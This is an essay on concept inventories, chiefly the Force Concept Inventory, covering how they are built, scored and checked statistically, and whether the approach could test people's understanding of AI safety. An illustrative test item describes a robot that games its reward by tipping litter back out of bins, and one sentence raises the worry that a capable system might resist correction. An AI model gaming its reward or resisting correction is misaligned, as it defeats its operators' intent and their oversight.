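# Concept Inventories as a Model for Testing AI Safety Knowledge

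## Concept inventories and the case for testing AI safety knowledge

A concept inventory is a short test of how well people understand a few core ideas in a subject. It is usually multiple-choice, and its wrong answers come from mistakes that real learners make, so choosing one gives some evidence of what a person believes. The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory, a physics test that Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer introduced in *Force Concept Inventory* (1992). They called it "a probe of belief systems" and denied that it was a test of intelligence. In *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories*, Madsen, McKagan and Sayre (2019) counted more than 60 such tests in physics and astronomy alone. Researchers have built others for biology, chemistry, pharmacology and cybersecurity.

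Madsen and colleagues describe the usual way to make a concept inventory. Developers collect learners' ideas through interviews or open-ended questions, then write answer choices in the learners' own words. They try the draft on more learners, ask experts whether the questions matter and the answers are right, give the test to large numbers of people, and revise it. Developers could use the same method to test knowledge of AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm.

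### The parts of a test

An *item* is one question of a test together with its answer choices. A test of AI safety knowledge might contain an item like this one, invented for illustration:

> A company trains a robot to clean a park. In training, the robot earns a point each time it drops a piece of litter into a bin. After a few weeks, it starts tipping the bins over and putting the same litter back in. What best explains the new behaviour?
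>
> A. The robot's camera has broken.
> B. The robot has developed its own wish to make a mess.
> C. The company gave points for litter in bins, but it wanted a clean park.
> D. The robot has not trained for long enough.

The *stem* asks the question, here in the sentence just before the choices. A *distractor* is a wrong choice that should attract people who hold a particular misconception. B is meant for people who explain a machine's behaviour by human motives. D is meant for people who think more training cures any fault, though more training on the same points would probably make the tipping worse. The *answer key* lists the choices that count as correct, here only C.

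These distractors are guesses, which are not enough for an inventory. *Development and Validation of Pharmacology Concept Inventory for Concept‐Based Learning* lists the usual sources of distractors as learners' open-ended answers, interviews, earlier research and expert review. To find out whether engineers make the mistake in B, someone would have to give a few dozen of them the stem without the answer choices and read what they write.

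The *construct* is the knowledge or ability that the test's makers want to measure. For the park item, it might be the understanding that a system can do well on a measure and still fail at the task it is meant to measure. *Reliability* is how consistent scores are, or how little of their variation comes from measurement error. If a regulator gets 18 of 25 items right on Monday and 9 on Thursday, without learning or forgetting anything in between, her scores are unreliable.

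*Validity* is how far evidence supports a given interpretation and use of test scores, for given people at a given time. C is the longest of the four choices above, and a practised test-taker might pick it for that reason. Her point would then be poor evidence that she understands the robot, however consistently she earned it. The main American guide to the subject, *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two other professional bodies, attaches validity to particular interpretations and uses of scores, so on its view anyone who calls a test "valid" should say which ones they mean.

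### Exams, quizzes, certificates and surveys

A teacher writes a course exam to find out whether students learned what the course taught, and usually to grade them. The results are hard to compare between classes. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (Genz, 2025) cites research in which teachers judged students' competence quite accurately but gave different grades to equally competent students. A concept inventory keeps the same questions from class to class, which makes comparison possible, but it leaves out most of what a course covers. Hestenes and colleagues warn that students with only moderate scores on their test may still get good grades in physics, because many exam problems require little more than putting numbers into the right equation.

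A recall quiz tests memory of facts or definitions. A person could memorise the definition of "reward hacking", the usual name for what the park robot does, and still choose D. Genz traces the Force Concept Inventory to the same kind of gap, in which students could state Newton's laws but not apply them to problems.

Professional certification is instead meant to decide whether one person meets a standard for a kind of work. Cybersecurity has many such certificates. Sherman, Herman and colleagues (2020), in *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity*, describe several of the best-known exams as mostly "informational, not conceptual". They were building a rival kind of test, so they are not neutral judges, though they do mention one certificate that requires a 24-hour practical exercise in breaking into systems. They knew of no scientific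 study of any of these exams, so whether their description is accurate remains an open question.

An opinion survey has no right or wrong answers. In 2019 Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how much priority AI safety should have, and reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that 68% wanted it to have more. The survey also asked researchers to rate their own familiarity with AI safety. It found that 3% said they were "not familiar at all" and 15% said they were "very familiar", the option for people who had worked on the topic. Severin Field's later survey of AI experts also asked for self-ratings. These are closer to a knowledge test than opinions are, but they cannot replace one, because a person who has misunderstood an idea may still feel familiar with it.

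### What AI safety covers

AI safety includes reliability problems, such as a driving system that works in sunshine but fails in snow. It also includes misuse, where the system does what its user asks and the user means harm. A third concern is systems that pursue goals nobody intended. The park robot is a small example, and the larger worry is that a very capable system might pursue such a goal and resist people's attempts to correct it. Many people also count the laws, standards and company policies that deal with these problems as part of AI safety.

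Researchers do not agree on what counts as AI safety research. A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers defined it as work that aims primarily to reduce the risks of AI rather than improve its capabilities. Its examples included research on long-term existential risks and policy research on how the public could benefit most from AI. For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues consulted people in the field and changed the definition to work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend.

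The two definitions cover different cases. Work on driving in snow clearly counts as AI safety under the 2019 definition, but is doubtful under the 2016 one because it also makes the car better at its job. Misuse fits the 2019 definition poorly, because a system that helps a criminal may be doing exactly what its operator intends. The share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety rose from 47% to 68% between the surveys, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the change of definition may explain the increase.

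The same problem is worse for a knowledge test, because where the field's borders are drawn determines what the test measures. Two tests with "AI safety" in the title could have no items in common. *The EvMed Assessment*, a paper on a test of evolutionary medicine, reserves the term "concept inventory" for tests of a fairly narrow idea, such as natural selection, and calls a test of an entire field a "programmatic assessment". By that usage, a test of AI safety as a whole would not be a concept inventory, though a test of how training shapes a system's behaviour might be. Madsen and colleagues apply the term to any research-based test of conceptual understanding, and this looser sense is more practical for a field whose borders are still disputed. The distinction still matters, because Hestenes and colleagues could divide the concept of force into six parts that together form one coherent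 theory, and AI safety has no comparable theory.

### Who would take the test, and why

This knowledge matters for decisions made by practitioners and policymakers. *Practitioners* are people who build, test or deploy AI, from researchers who train models to the hospital staff who install them. *Policymakers* are legislators, their staff and regulators. An engineer who believes D will train the park robot for longer, while an official who believes A will ask for a rule about cameras.

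The case for testing these people rests on an analogy with physics, where teachers had assumed they knew what their students understood. Hestenes and colleagues report that most professors at first found the questions on the Force Concept Inventory too trivial to be informative, and were then shocked by their own students' results. According to Madsen and colleagues, instructors often see scores well below what random guessing would produce, because the wrong answer choices match what students already think. If something similar is true of AI safety, then job titles, years of experience and self-rated familiarity are poor guides to who understands it.

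Before developers could write distractors for an AI safety inventory, they would have to find out whether people hold shared and stable misconceptions about the subject. In physics, the same errors turn up in class after class because students form their beliefs about motion from years of pushing and throwing things. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of advanced AI. People may reason instead from ordinary software, from other people or from films, and an engineer and a legislator may make quite different mistakes.

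### Four uses, and the evidence each needs

Once a test exists, people tend to reuse it for new purposes. The National Academies' *Tests as Measurements* holds that each new purpose needs its own validation. Four such purposes are likely for a test of AI safety knowledge.

The most modest is judging a training course. A ministry might test its staff before and after a two-day course on AI and compare the averages. Chance errors in individual scores matter little here, since they tend to cancel in a large enough group. Guessing does little damage either. Suppose that each item has five choices and that people who do not know an answer guess at random. A group that knows a fraction *k* of the answers will then score, on average,

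*k* + (1 − *k*)/5 = 0.2 + 0.8*k*.

Subtracting the first average from the second removes the 0.2. The measured gain is a fifth smaller than the true one, but this proportion is the same for every course, so the courses can still be compared. The ministry does need evidence that the items cover things the course could change and that the trainers did not rehearse the answers. Results from similar staff who took no course would help to show that the course caused the gain.

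Inventories can also be used to describe a group, for example by estimating what share of a regulator's technical staff believes that more training cures any fault. They suit this purpose well, and the pharmacology paper lists showing how common a misconception is across groups as one of their main functions. The evidence has to cover who took the test as well as what was on it. Only 17% of the 3,030 researchers Zhang and colleagues contacted completed any part of their survey, and people who volunteer for a knowledge test may differ even more from those who decline. Comparing engineers with lawyers also requires evidence that both groups read the items in the same way.

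Diagnosing one person's misunderstandings puts far more weight on each answer. Hestenes and colleagues list diagnosis first among the uses of their test, but they advise against giving "great weight to individual items" because students sometimes choose the right answer for the wrong reasons and occasionally slip when they know better. They learned most from interviews in which students explained their choices. For the park item, a trainer would need evidence that people who choose B attribute wishes to machines, and that they do so on other items too. If the trainer uses the answer to start a conversation, a wrong diagnosis wastes a few minutes.

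A wrong inference from a test score does the most harm when the test is used to certify or select individuals, since a person may lose a job over it. The National Academies require evidence that scores are related to performance outside the test, such as how well people do the job. The measurement error also has to be small enough that chance does not decide who passes. Inventories have a poor record for this use. Madsen and colleagues cite a study by Henderson in which some students with very low scores at the start of a physics course went on to earn an A, so the test would have been a bad way to choose who could enrol.

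High stakes also change how test-takers behave. Madsen and colleagues report another study in which scores on an electricity and magnetism inventory were higher when instructors put its questions on the final exam. The students may have tried harder or prepared for the questions, and the scores alone cannot show which. Sherman and colleagues chose to measure teaching rather than individuals partly because a high-stakes test would have needed strict security and new questions for every sitting. Many employers told them they wanted a hiring test anyway.

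### Whether the model carries over

How useful this model is for AI safety depends on whether developers can reuse the methods for building an inventory, from choosing the concepts and collecting people's mistakes to checking the items statistically. It also depends on whether the interpretation of a score can stay valid when the subject changes quickly.

The correct answers to some AI safety questions may change over time, a problem that physics inventories have not had to face. PhysPort, a website that supplies physics tests to teachers, dates the latest version of the Force Concept Inventory to 1995. Its answer key will not go out of date, because the forces between a truck and a car in a collision will always be equal and opposite. An AI safety item whose answer depends on what current systems can do may need a new key within a year.

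## How the Force Concept Inventory was built from students' wrong answers

The Force Concept Inventory grew out of the Mechanics Diagnostic Test, an earlier test from Arizona State University presented in *The initial knowledge state of college physics students* (Halloun and Hestenes, 1985). Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes built it to find out what students believed about motion before they took physics, and how much a course changed those beliefs. An ordinary exam would have shown how much of Newton's physics the students lacked, but not what they believed instead.

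### From written answers to answer choices

Halloun and Hestenes began with questions about simple motion that were likely to bring out mistakes other researchers had reported. In the early versions, students wrote answers in their own words. Halloun and Hestenes then used the answers that reflected the most common misconceptions as the wrong choices in a multiple-choice version. The work lasted three years, and more than 1,000 students took some version of the test.

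Multiple choice made the test quick to mark, but it could also have changed what the test measured, since a student may pick a listed answer she would never have thought of herself. Halloun and Hestenes compared scores on the written and multiple-choice versions and found similar distributions. This suggests that the format made little difference to the scores of a class as a whole, but it doesn't prove that each student would have answered both versions the same way.

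The researchers also checked the answer key and the wording. Physics professors and graduate students commented on drafts, and 11 graduate students who took the test all agreed on the correct answers. Interviews with 22 beginners showed that they understood the questions and the choices. The researchers then went through the answers of 31 students with A grades, looking for shared mistakes that bad wording might explain, and found none.

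The interviews also tested how firmly students held their beliefs. *Common sense concepts about motion* (Halloun and Hestenes, 1985) reports that the students repeated their earlier answers and gave them up slowly, even after some of them saw the interviewer give a demonstration that contradicted those answers. One student had said that a ball released from a circular path would keep curving for a while. After watching a ball fly off along a parabola, he replied that it still curved at first, but too briefly to see "with the naked eye". Most of the stubborn students changed their minds only when they noticed that their own arguments conflicted.

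These beliefs were stable but did not form a coherent theory. Before the course, 47% of 478 university students showed at least once that they thought an object slows down when no net force acts on it, but only 1% kept to that belief across all the similar questions. Halloun and Hestenes describe the students' ideas as "bundles of loosely related and sometimes inconsistent concepts". A wrong choice is therefore good evidence of how a student thinks about the situation in that question, but weaker evidence of what she thinks about force in general.

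### The two tables of 1992

Hestenes worked on the 1992 inventory with two high-school teachers, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer. According to *Multiple Choice Concept Tests*, a history and review of the inventory, they took 14 of its 29 questions unchanged from the earlier test. Their main advance was a pair of tables that link the answer choices to ideas.

The first table divides Newton's concept of force into six parts, or "dimensions", and lists the correct choices that belong to each. The second lists 28 misconceptions, by the authors' count, with the wrong choices that suggest each one. It groups them into six categories that correspond roughly to the six dimensions:

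| Dimension | What a student has to understand | Examples of competing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Kinematics | Position, velocity and acceleration are different things | Two objects side by side must have the same speed |
| First law | With no net force, an object keeps its speed and direction | A moving object carries an inner force, or "impetus", that runs out |
| Second law | A constant force produces a constant acceleration | Speed is proportional to force |
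| Third law | Two objects exert equal and opposite forces on each other | The heavier or more active object exerts more force |
| Superposition | Several forces on one object add up, with their directions | The largest force, or the latest, decides the motion |
| Kinds of force | Surfaces, fluids and gravity all exert forces | Obstacles exert no force |

A teacher can look up any wrong answer in the second table to see which misconception it may reflect. Some answers could reflect more than one. In a question about a ball on a string that breaks, for example, one choice is listed under three different misconceptions.

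Some of the links also depend on interviews, because nobody could guess them from the wording. One question is why a rubber ball bounces off the floor, and two of the wrong choices mention the conservation of energy and of momentum. Hestenes and colleagues classify both under the belief that only active agents, usually living things, exert forces, because students appealed to that belief when explaining them.

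### The truck and the car

The second question of the inventory asks about a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car. In paraphrase, its choices are:

> A. The truck pushes harder on the car than the car pushes back.
> B. The car pushes harder on the truck than the truck pushes back.
> C. Neither exerts a force, and the car is crushed because it is in the way.
> D. The truck exerts a force on the car, but the car exerts none on the truck.
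> E. Each exerts the same amount of force on the other.

E is the Newtonian answer. The car fares worse because it is lighter. Acceleration equals force divided by mass, so if the truck is ten times as heavy, the same force changes the car's velocity ten times as fast as the truck's.

Hestenes and colleagues list answers A and D as signs of the belief that "greater mass implies greater force". They trace this belief to a metaphor in which a collision is a fight that the stronger side wins. Answer C is a sign of the belief that obstacles exert no force, and answer B is not in the table of misconceptions.

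In regular physics classes at Arizona high schools, 73% of students chose A before the course and 66% still chose it afterwards. The share choosing E rose only from 21% to 33%. In an honours class that Wells taught himself, it rose from 17% to 90%, so the belief can be changed, though with difficulty.

Two later questions show why one item is not enough. A small car pushes a broken-down truck back to town, first while speeding up and then at a steady speed. The two vehicles exert equal forces on each other in both cases, as they do in the collision. After the course, 19% of the Arizona students in regular classes answered correctly for the car that was speeding up, and 64% for the car at a steady speed. When the car was speeding up, 69% thought it pushed harder than the truck, although it was lighter. They had switched from believing that the heavier vehicle exerts more force to believing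 that the more active one does.

The 64% probably overstates what they understood. The forces on a *single* object balance when it moves at a steady speed, and a student who confuses this with the forces *between* two objects will get the question right by accident. Hestenes and colleagues found this confusion in three graduate students they interviewed about the car that was speeding up.

### Why wrong answers carry more information

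Interviews with 20 of Wells's students showed that those who understood an idea rarely chose a wrong answer about it, but those who did not understand it fairly often chose the right answer for bad reasons.

Suppose, for illustration, that students who understand an idea answer correctly 95% of the time, and that those who do not understand it still do so 30% of the time. A wrong answer is then 14 times as likely from a student who lacks the idea (70% against 5%), but a right answer is only about three times as likely from a student who has it (95% against 30%). A wrong answer also suggests *which* mistake the student is making. This supports the authors' view that errors are more informative than correct choices.

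It also explains why they are cautious about single items, which a student can get right by luck. They look instead for a consistent pattern across the whole test, which a student is unlikely to produce by accident. They treat a score as an upper limit on what the student understands, except perhaps when it is above about 80%.

The authors carried out no formal validation of the new test, arguing that it closely resembled the old one. That argument is weak for the half of the questions that were new. Researchers later disputed what the test measures and whether it is fair to all groups. The interviews and response data exposed some faults. The authors dropped two problems because graduate students kept misreading small words such as prepositions. They also conceded that a question about two people pulling a crate had failed, because a student could reach the right answer by assuming that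 the stronger person wins.

The 1995 revision has 30 questions. PhysPort describes it as less ambiguous and less likely to reward wrong reasoning.

### The 1992 scores and normalised gain

By 1992, more than 1,500 high-school students and 500 university students had taken the inventory. Wells and Swackhamer taught without lectures, and their students used computers in experiments, which they discussed at length. Most of the other teachers taught conventionally.

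Comparing raw gains between classes can mislead, because a class that starts high has less room to improve. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, therefore divides a class's gain by the largest gain it could have made. This is the *normalised gain*, where *pre* and *post* are the average percentages before and after the course:

*g* = (post − pre) / (100 − pre).

For the regular classes in Arizona, which went from 27% to 48%, *g* = 21/73, or about 0.29. Wells's regular class went from 28% to 64%, so *g* = 36/72 = 0.50. Applied to other classes in the 1992 paper, the formula gives:

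| Class | Students | Before | After | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona high schools, regular | 612 | 27% | 48% | 0.29 |
| Wells, regular | 18 | 28% | 64% | 0.50 |
| Arizona high schools, honours | 118 | 33% | 56% | 0.34 |
| Wells, honours | 30 | 42% | 78% | 0.62 |
| Arizona State University, regular | 139 | 52% | 63% | 0.23 |
| Arizona State University, Van Heuvelen's preparatory course | 116 | 34% | 63% | 0.44 |

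Both of Wells's classes gained 36 points, but the honours class started higher, so its gain was a larger share of the points it could still gain. The courses in the last two rows finished with the same score, although the preparatory course took weaker students. Its teacher, Alan Van Heuvelen, used methods similar to Wells's.

Guessing shrinks a raw gain, but normalised gain corrects for this. If a class knows a fraction *k*₁ of the answers before the course and *k*₂ after it, and gets a fraction *c* of the rest right by luck, its first score falls short of full marks by (1 − *c*)(1 − *k*₁) and it gains (1 − *c*)(*k*₂ − *k*₁). Dividing the gain by the shortfall removes *c*:

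*g* = (*k*₂ − *k*₁) / (1 − *k*₁).

This works only if *c* is the same before and after the course. On a concept inventory, *c* may change, because distractors that attract beginners may become less attractive as students learn.

Wells's figures warrant some caution. His regular class had only 18 students, and that alone makes its final average uncertain by about 5 points. Unlike the other teachers, he and Swackhamer also knew the test when they taught, though Hestenes and colleagues insist that the two were careful not to teach to it.

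The Arizona teachers then spent six weeks learning Wells's method, but their students' scores hardly changed the following year. The authors attribute this to the teachers becoming absorbed in the computers and activities and missing the teaching ideas behind them. The 1992 data therefore show that large gains were possible, but not what another teacher would have to do to get them.

### Hake's survey

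Richard Hake, a physicist at Indiana University, gathered much broader evidence. From 1992 he asked physics teachers, in talks and on mailing lists, to send him their classes' scores from before and after a course. He collected scores from 62 courses, with 6,542 students at high schools, colleges and universities. Some courses had used the 1985 test and the others the inventory.

Hake classified the courses by how their instructors reported teaching them. "Traditional" courses relied mainly on lectures, step-by-step laboratory exercises, and exams that students could pass by following set procedures. In "interactive engagement" courses, students worked through ideas actively and got immediate feedback from one another or the teacher.

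The 14 traditional courses had an average normalised gain of 0.23 (standard deviation 0.04), and the 48 interactive courses averaged 0.48 (standard deviation 0.14). All of the traditional courses and seven of the interactive ones fell below 0.3, and no course reached 0.7. Normalised gain had almost no correlation with how much a class knew at the start (0.02), while raw gain had a clear negative correlation (−0.49). This supports using normalised gain to compare very different classes.

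Hake's survey was not a random sample. He says that teachers with good results were more likely to send them in, so the average for interactive courses is probably too high, and the survey cannot be used to estimate how well the typical course worked. But Hake was asking whether interactive methods *can* take a class well beyond what traditional teaching achieves, and a sample that favours successful courses is enough to answer that.

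Teachers who tried new methods might also have been better teachers or had better students. Comparing courses within one institution reduces the concern about students, and at five institutions Hake found that interactive courses were ahead by 0.23 to 0.33. He doubted that teachers had coached their students on the questions, partly because even the best interactive course reached only 0.69.

A 2016 meta-analysis, which PhysPort summarises, covers 31,000 college students in 450 classes. Its average for traditional lectures, 0.22, is almost the same as Hake's. Its average for interactive teaching, 0.39, is clearly lower than his, as one would expect if his volunteers had been unusually successful. The advantage of interactive teaching is still large, but smaller than in Hake's data.

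### How the test changed teaching

Teachers took these results seriously partly because they could repeat them with their own students. Harvard physicist Eric Mazur recalls that when he read about students who thought a heavy truck exerts more force than a light car, his first reaction was "Not my students". He gave his class the 1985 test, and one student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught them or "by the way I think about these things".

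The scores shocked Mazur. *Newton, One-on-One*, a profile of him, reports that he relied mainly on lectures until he came across the test in 1989, and soon changed how he taught. He developed Peer Instruction, in which students answer a conceptual question in class, argue about it with their neighbours and answer again. Crouch and Mazur (2001), in *Peer Instruction*, reviewed ten years of the method's use at Harvard and found that students improved at both conceptual reasoning and quantitative problem solving.

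That second result matters because teachers might fear that time spent on concepts leaves students worse at calculation. Hake's data support the same conclusion. In the 30 courses that also gave a problem-solving test, average scores on the two tests correlated at 0.91, and students in interactive courses generally did better on both.

The inventory's success also made its questions harder to keep secret. In 1998 Hake complained that some institutions were handing out the answers. He feared that the inventory might be useful for only another year, but teachers and researchers kept using it.

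### Four conditions behind the inventory

The method worked in physics partly because introductory mechanics has a settled theory that conflicts with firm everyday intuitions. It also helped that large numbers of university students take a standard course in the subject.

When a theory is settled, every question about it has a defensible answer, even if that answer is inconvenient. One item asks which forces act on a book lying on a table. Strictly, the surrounding air gives the book a slight net push upwards, but hardly any students at any level chose the answer that included it. Hestenes and colleagues decided to also accept the answer that left out the air. They could make this exception deliberately because nobody disputed the physics.

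The test's wrong answer choices came from students' intuitions. On the 1985 test, Halloun and Hestenes classed 65% of students as holding mainly impetus beliefs before the course, and only 17% as mainly Newtonian. Fourteenth-century philosophers defended much the same idea of impetus, so it clearly does not come from any one textbook. Because each new class makes the same mistakes, a test developer can collect them once and use them for decades. Hestenes and colleagues told teachers that they need not repeat the interviews with every class.

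Halloun and Hestenes tested the classes of four professors who used the same textbook and covered the same chapters. One professor stressed theory, one stressed demonstrations, one stressed worked problems, and one followed the book. Average scores rose by 13 percentage points in three of the classes and by 11 in the other. If the professors had taught different material, nobody could have told whether such small gains reflected the lecturing or the choice of topics.

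Finally, developers had plenty of people to test. Arizona State required introductory physics for many degrees, and about 80% of the students in its calculus-based course were future engineers. The inventory took Harvard students 23 minutes on average, so it fitted easily into a class. Each term brought new students who had not seen the questions, so Halloun and Hestenes could try a revised draft on them.

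## Statistical checks on questions and scores

Once a few hundred people have taken a draft test, its developers can run statistical checks on the answers to find faults in the questions that an expert reading them would miss. The most basic of these checks is item analysis. Traxler, Henderson and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature on the Force Concept Inventory in *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* and found no published work that had formally carried out an item analysis, although teachers had been using the test for about 25 years. The item numbers below are those of the 1995 revision.

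### Difficulty and discrimination

An item's *difficulty*, *P*, is the share of people who answer it correctly, so despite the name, a higher *P* means an easier item. Developers usually review items with a *P* below 0.2 or above 0.8, because an item that almost everyone gets right or wrong does little to distinguish between test-takers.

*Discrimination*, *D*, shows whether people who do well on the whole test also do well on the item. It compares the top 27% of scorers with the bottom 27%:

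*D* = *P*(top group) − *P*(bottom group).

For tests with strong distractors, developers want *D* above 0.2. A low value may mean that the question is poorly worded or that most people guessed.

These cutoffs need some judgement. The largest sample that Traxler and colleagues studied was 4,716 students at the end of a mechanics course for scientists and engineers. Among the men, items 1 and 29 both failed, with discriminations of 0.10 and 0.09. But 97% of the men got item 1 right. Even if the other 3% had all been in the bottom group, *D* could not have exceeded 0.03/0.27, or 0.11, so the item did about as well as such an easy item can. Item 29, on the forces acting on an object that rests on a surface, had a *P* of 0.83, which allows a *D* of up to 0.63. Its low *D* is a real fault, because weak students got the item right almost as often as strong ones.

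Difficulty also depends on who takes the test. In the same course, six items were too hard by the usual cutoff before teaching, and 13 were too easy afterwards. A test that suits parliamentary staff could be too easy for machine-learning researchers, even if nothing is wrong with its items.

### Cronbach's alpha

*Cronbach's alpha* is the most common measure of reliability. It is high when people who get one item right tend to get the others right too. In its simplest form, for a test of *k* items with an average correlation *r* between pairs of items,

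α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Developers usually accept an alpha of 0.7 for research and want 0.9 when much depends on the result. Traxler and colleagues found values of 0.84, 0.90 and 0.86 in their three samples.

Alpha reflects the length of a test as well as its quality. If the average correlation between items is only 0.15, a 10-item test has an alpha of 0.64, a 30-item test 0.84 and a 60-item test 0.91. An alpha of 0.84 therefore does not show that the items are closely related, and a high alpha is harder to reach with the few questions that busy officials may have time to answer.

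Developers also recalculate alpha with one item left out at a time. If alpha rises, the omitted item was making the scores less consistent. For the men in the largest sample, alpha rose only when item 29 was left out.

### Item response theory

*Item response theory* places people and items on the same scale. A person's ability is θ (theta), which by convention has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the two-parameter model, each item has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, and the chance of a correct answer is

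*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

When a person's ability equals the item's difficulty, the chance is one half. The larger *a* is, the more steeply the chance rises around that point.

Take an item with *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.5. For a person of average ability, −*a*(θ − *b*) is −1.2 × (0 − 0.5), or 0.6. Since exp(0.6) is about 1.82, the chance is 1/2.82, or about 0.35. For a person one standard deviation above average, the same steps give 1/1.55, or about 0.65. An item of equal difficulty with *a* = 0.4 separates these two people much less well:

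| Ability θ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if *a* = 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Chance if *a* = 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Item 29 of the inventory is an extreme case. Its estimates for men were *a* = 0.09 and *b* = −18.4, although difficulties (*b*) normally lie between −4 and 4. The formula gives an average man an 84% chance of answering correctly and a man one standard deviation above average an 85% chance.

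The Rasch model is a simpler version that sets *a* to 1 for every item. A three-parameter model adds a chance of guessing correctly, but it suits concept inventories poorly because people who do not know the answer are drawn to particular distractors. Traxler and colleagues tried it and got guessing rates that were implausibly high for students who had done so well.

These models are attractive mainly because, if they fit, an item's *a* and *b* do not depend on whether strong or weak people took it. Developers can then compare groups who took partly different sets of items, or check whether an item has become easier over the years. A computer can also choose each item based on a person's earlier answers, which shortens the test. *Balancing content of computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory*, by Yasuda and Hull, describes ongoing work on such a version.

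### How many people each check needs

| Check | Test-takers needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | About 100 | A *P* near 0.5 is then accurate to within about 0.10 |
| Cronbach's alpha | About 100 | An alpha of 0.84 is then accurate to within about 0.05 |
| Discrimination | About 400 | Only the top and bottom groups count; with 100 people, each has 27 members and *D* can be off by 0.25 |
| Two-parameter model | 200 to 500 | It estimates two numbers for every item and an ability for every person |
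| Factor analysis | Several hundred at least, preferably thousands | 30 items form 435 pairs, and most of the correlations are small |
| Fairness between groups | 1,000 to 1,500, if one group is much smaller | The smaller group must have enough members at each level of ability |

The ranges for the two-parameter model and for fairness come from Traxler and colleagues. The figures in the first three rows follow from ordinary sampling error, and the figure for factor analysis is only a rule of thumb.

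These sample sizes are easy to reach in first-year physics but not in AI safety. Only 524 machine-learning researchers completed at least part of the survey by Zhang and colleagues. A test with that many takers could support a two-parameter model, but probably not a comparison between a small minority of takers and the rest.

### Factor analysis and the dispute of 1995

Hestenes and colleagues divided the concept of force into six dimensions, so a teacher might want six sub-scores. *Factor analysis* is the usual way to check whether students' answers support them. Suppose that students who get one question on Newton's third law right usually get the other third-law questions right too, however they do on the rest. Factor analysis finds such clusters from the correlations between questions and treats each cluster as the effect of a hidden variable, called a factor. The calculation uses only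 whether each answer was right or wrong, so someone has to read the questions in a cluster and decide what they have in common.

Huffman and Heller (1995), in *What does the force concept inventory actually measure?*, used factor analysis on two groups of students. They found two factors for 145 high-school students, which they called "Newton's 3rd law" and "Kinds of Forces", but only "Kinds of Forces" for 750 university students. They concluded that the items were "only loosely related to each other" and that teachers should not divide the test into the six dimensions. They also doubted that the test measured students' understanding of a single force concept.

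Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, accepted Huffman and Heller's data but not their conclusion. They argued that the six dimensions describe Newton's theory, not the way students think, which both sides agreed was disorganised. Most of the students in the study were not yet thinking in Newton's terms, so right answers given for wrong reasons would hide any pattern. The lack of clusters also supported Hestenes and Halloun's advice to use only the total score. They "guaranteed" that if Huffman and Heller tested physics professors instead, every question would correlate almost perfectly with every other.

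Heller and Huffman (1995) replied in *Interpreting the force concept inventory* that even high scores did not show a coherent concept of force. They studied 103 university students who scored above 85%, and only 22 of the 300 correlations they could calculate between pairs of items were above 0.19.

Halloun and Hestenes, in *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, then showed that the correlation itself was to blame. For two items, let *a* be the number of people who get both wrong, *d* the number who get both right, and *b* and *c* the numbers who miss only one or only the other. The correlation is

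*r* = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

In a group of 500 people who nearly all understand the idea, *r* is 1 if 499 get both items right and one gets both wrong. It is −0.002 if 498 get both right and the other two each miss a different item. The group makes two mistakes in either case. If nobody makes a mistake, *r* is 0/0, which is undefined.

The arithmetic is correct, and it refutes both the argument from the 103 students and the guarantee about physics professors, whose answers would vary too little to show much correlation. Huffman and Heller's narrower point about the six dimensions still stood, since neither side had statistical evidence for six sub-scores. Huffman and Heller did not dispute the test's main use. According to Halloun and Hestenes, their critics agreed that it was the best test available for judging introductory physics courses.

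Some developers have since decided against factor analysis. Genz left it out when validating the flight-physics inventory, reasoning that nobody can understand lift without also understanding drag, so the items are bound to be related.

### What later models found

With larger samples, researchers found more factors, but not the original six dimensions. Scott, Schumayer and Gray settled on five factors for 2,150 students. Semak and colleagues settled on six for the final tests of 427 students. Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory*, found nine in the same 4,716 final tests that Traxler and colleagues used.

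Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors. Stewart and colleagues compared several rules on their own data:

| Rule for choosing the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|
| Each factor must explain at least 5–10% more of the variation (Huffman and Heller's rule) | 2 |
| Stop where a plot of the variation explained by each factor bends | 3 or 4 |
| Take the best value on three common indices of fit | 5 |
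| Keep factors that explain more than they would in random data | 6 |
| Keep factors that explain more than a single item does | 7 |
| Stop when another factor brings no statistically significant improvement | 9 |

Their method extends the two-parameter model by giving each person several abilities. The term *a*(θ − *b*) becomes *a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + … + *d*, where *d* reflects how easy the item is. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

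Many of the nine factors reflected how the test was written. Several groups of questions, such as the four about a drifting rocket, share a description, and a student who misreads it may get the whole group wrong. The test also contains pairs of questions that need almost the same reasoning, apparently by accident. When Stewart and colleagues kept only one question from each group and each pair, 18 questions and six factors remained. Those factors made little physical sense; one, for example, combined a question about an elevator with a question about the speeds of two blocks.

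The researchers then broke experts' solutions into separate principles, specified in advance which items needed which principle, and tested versions of this scheme against the students' answers. The best version treated Newton's first and second laws as different abilities and added a general ability that affected every item. It fitted the data better than the 1992 scheme. But most items require several principles, and only the third law has several items that test it alone.

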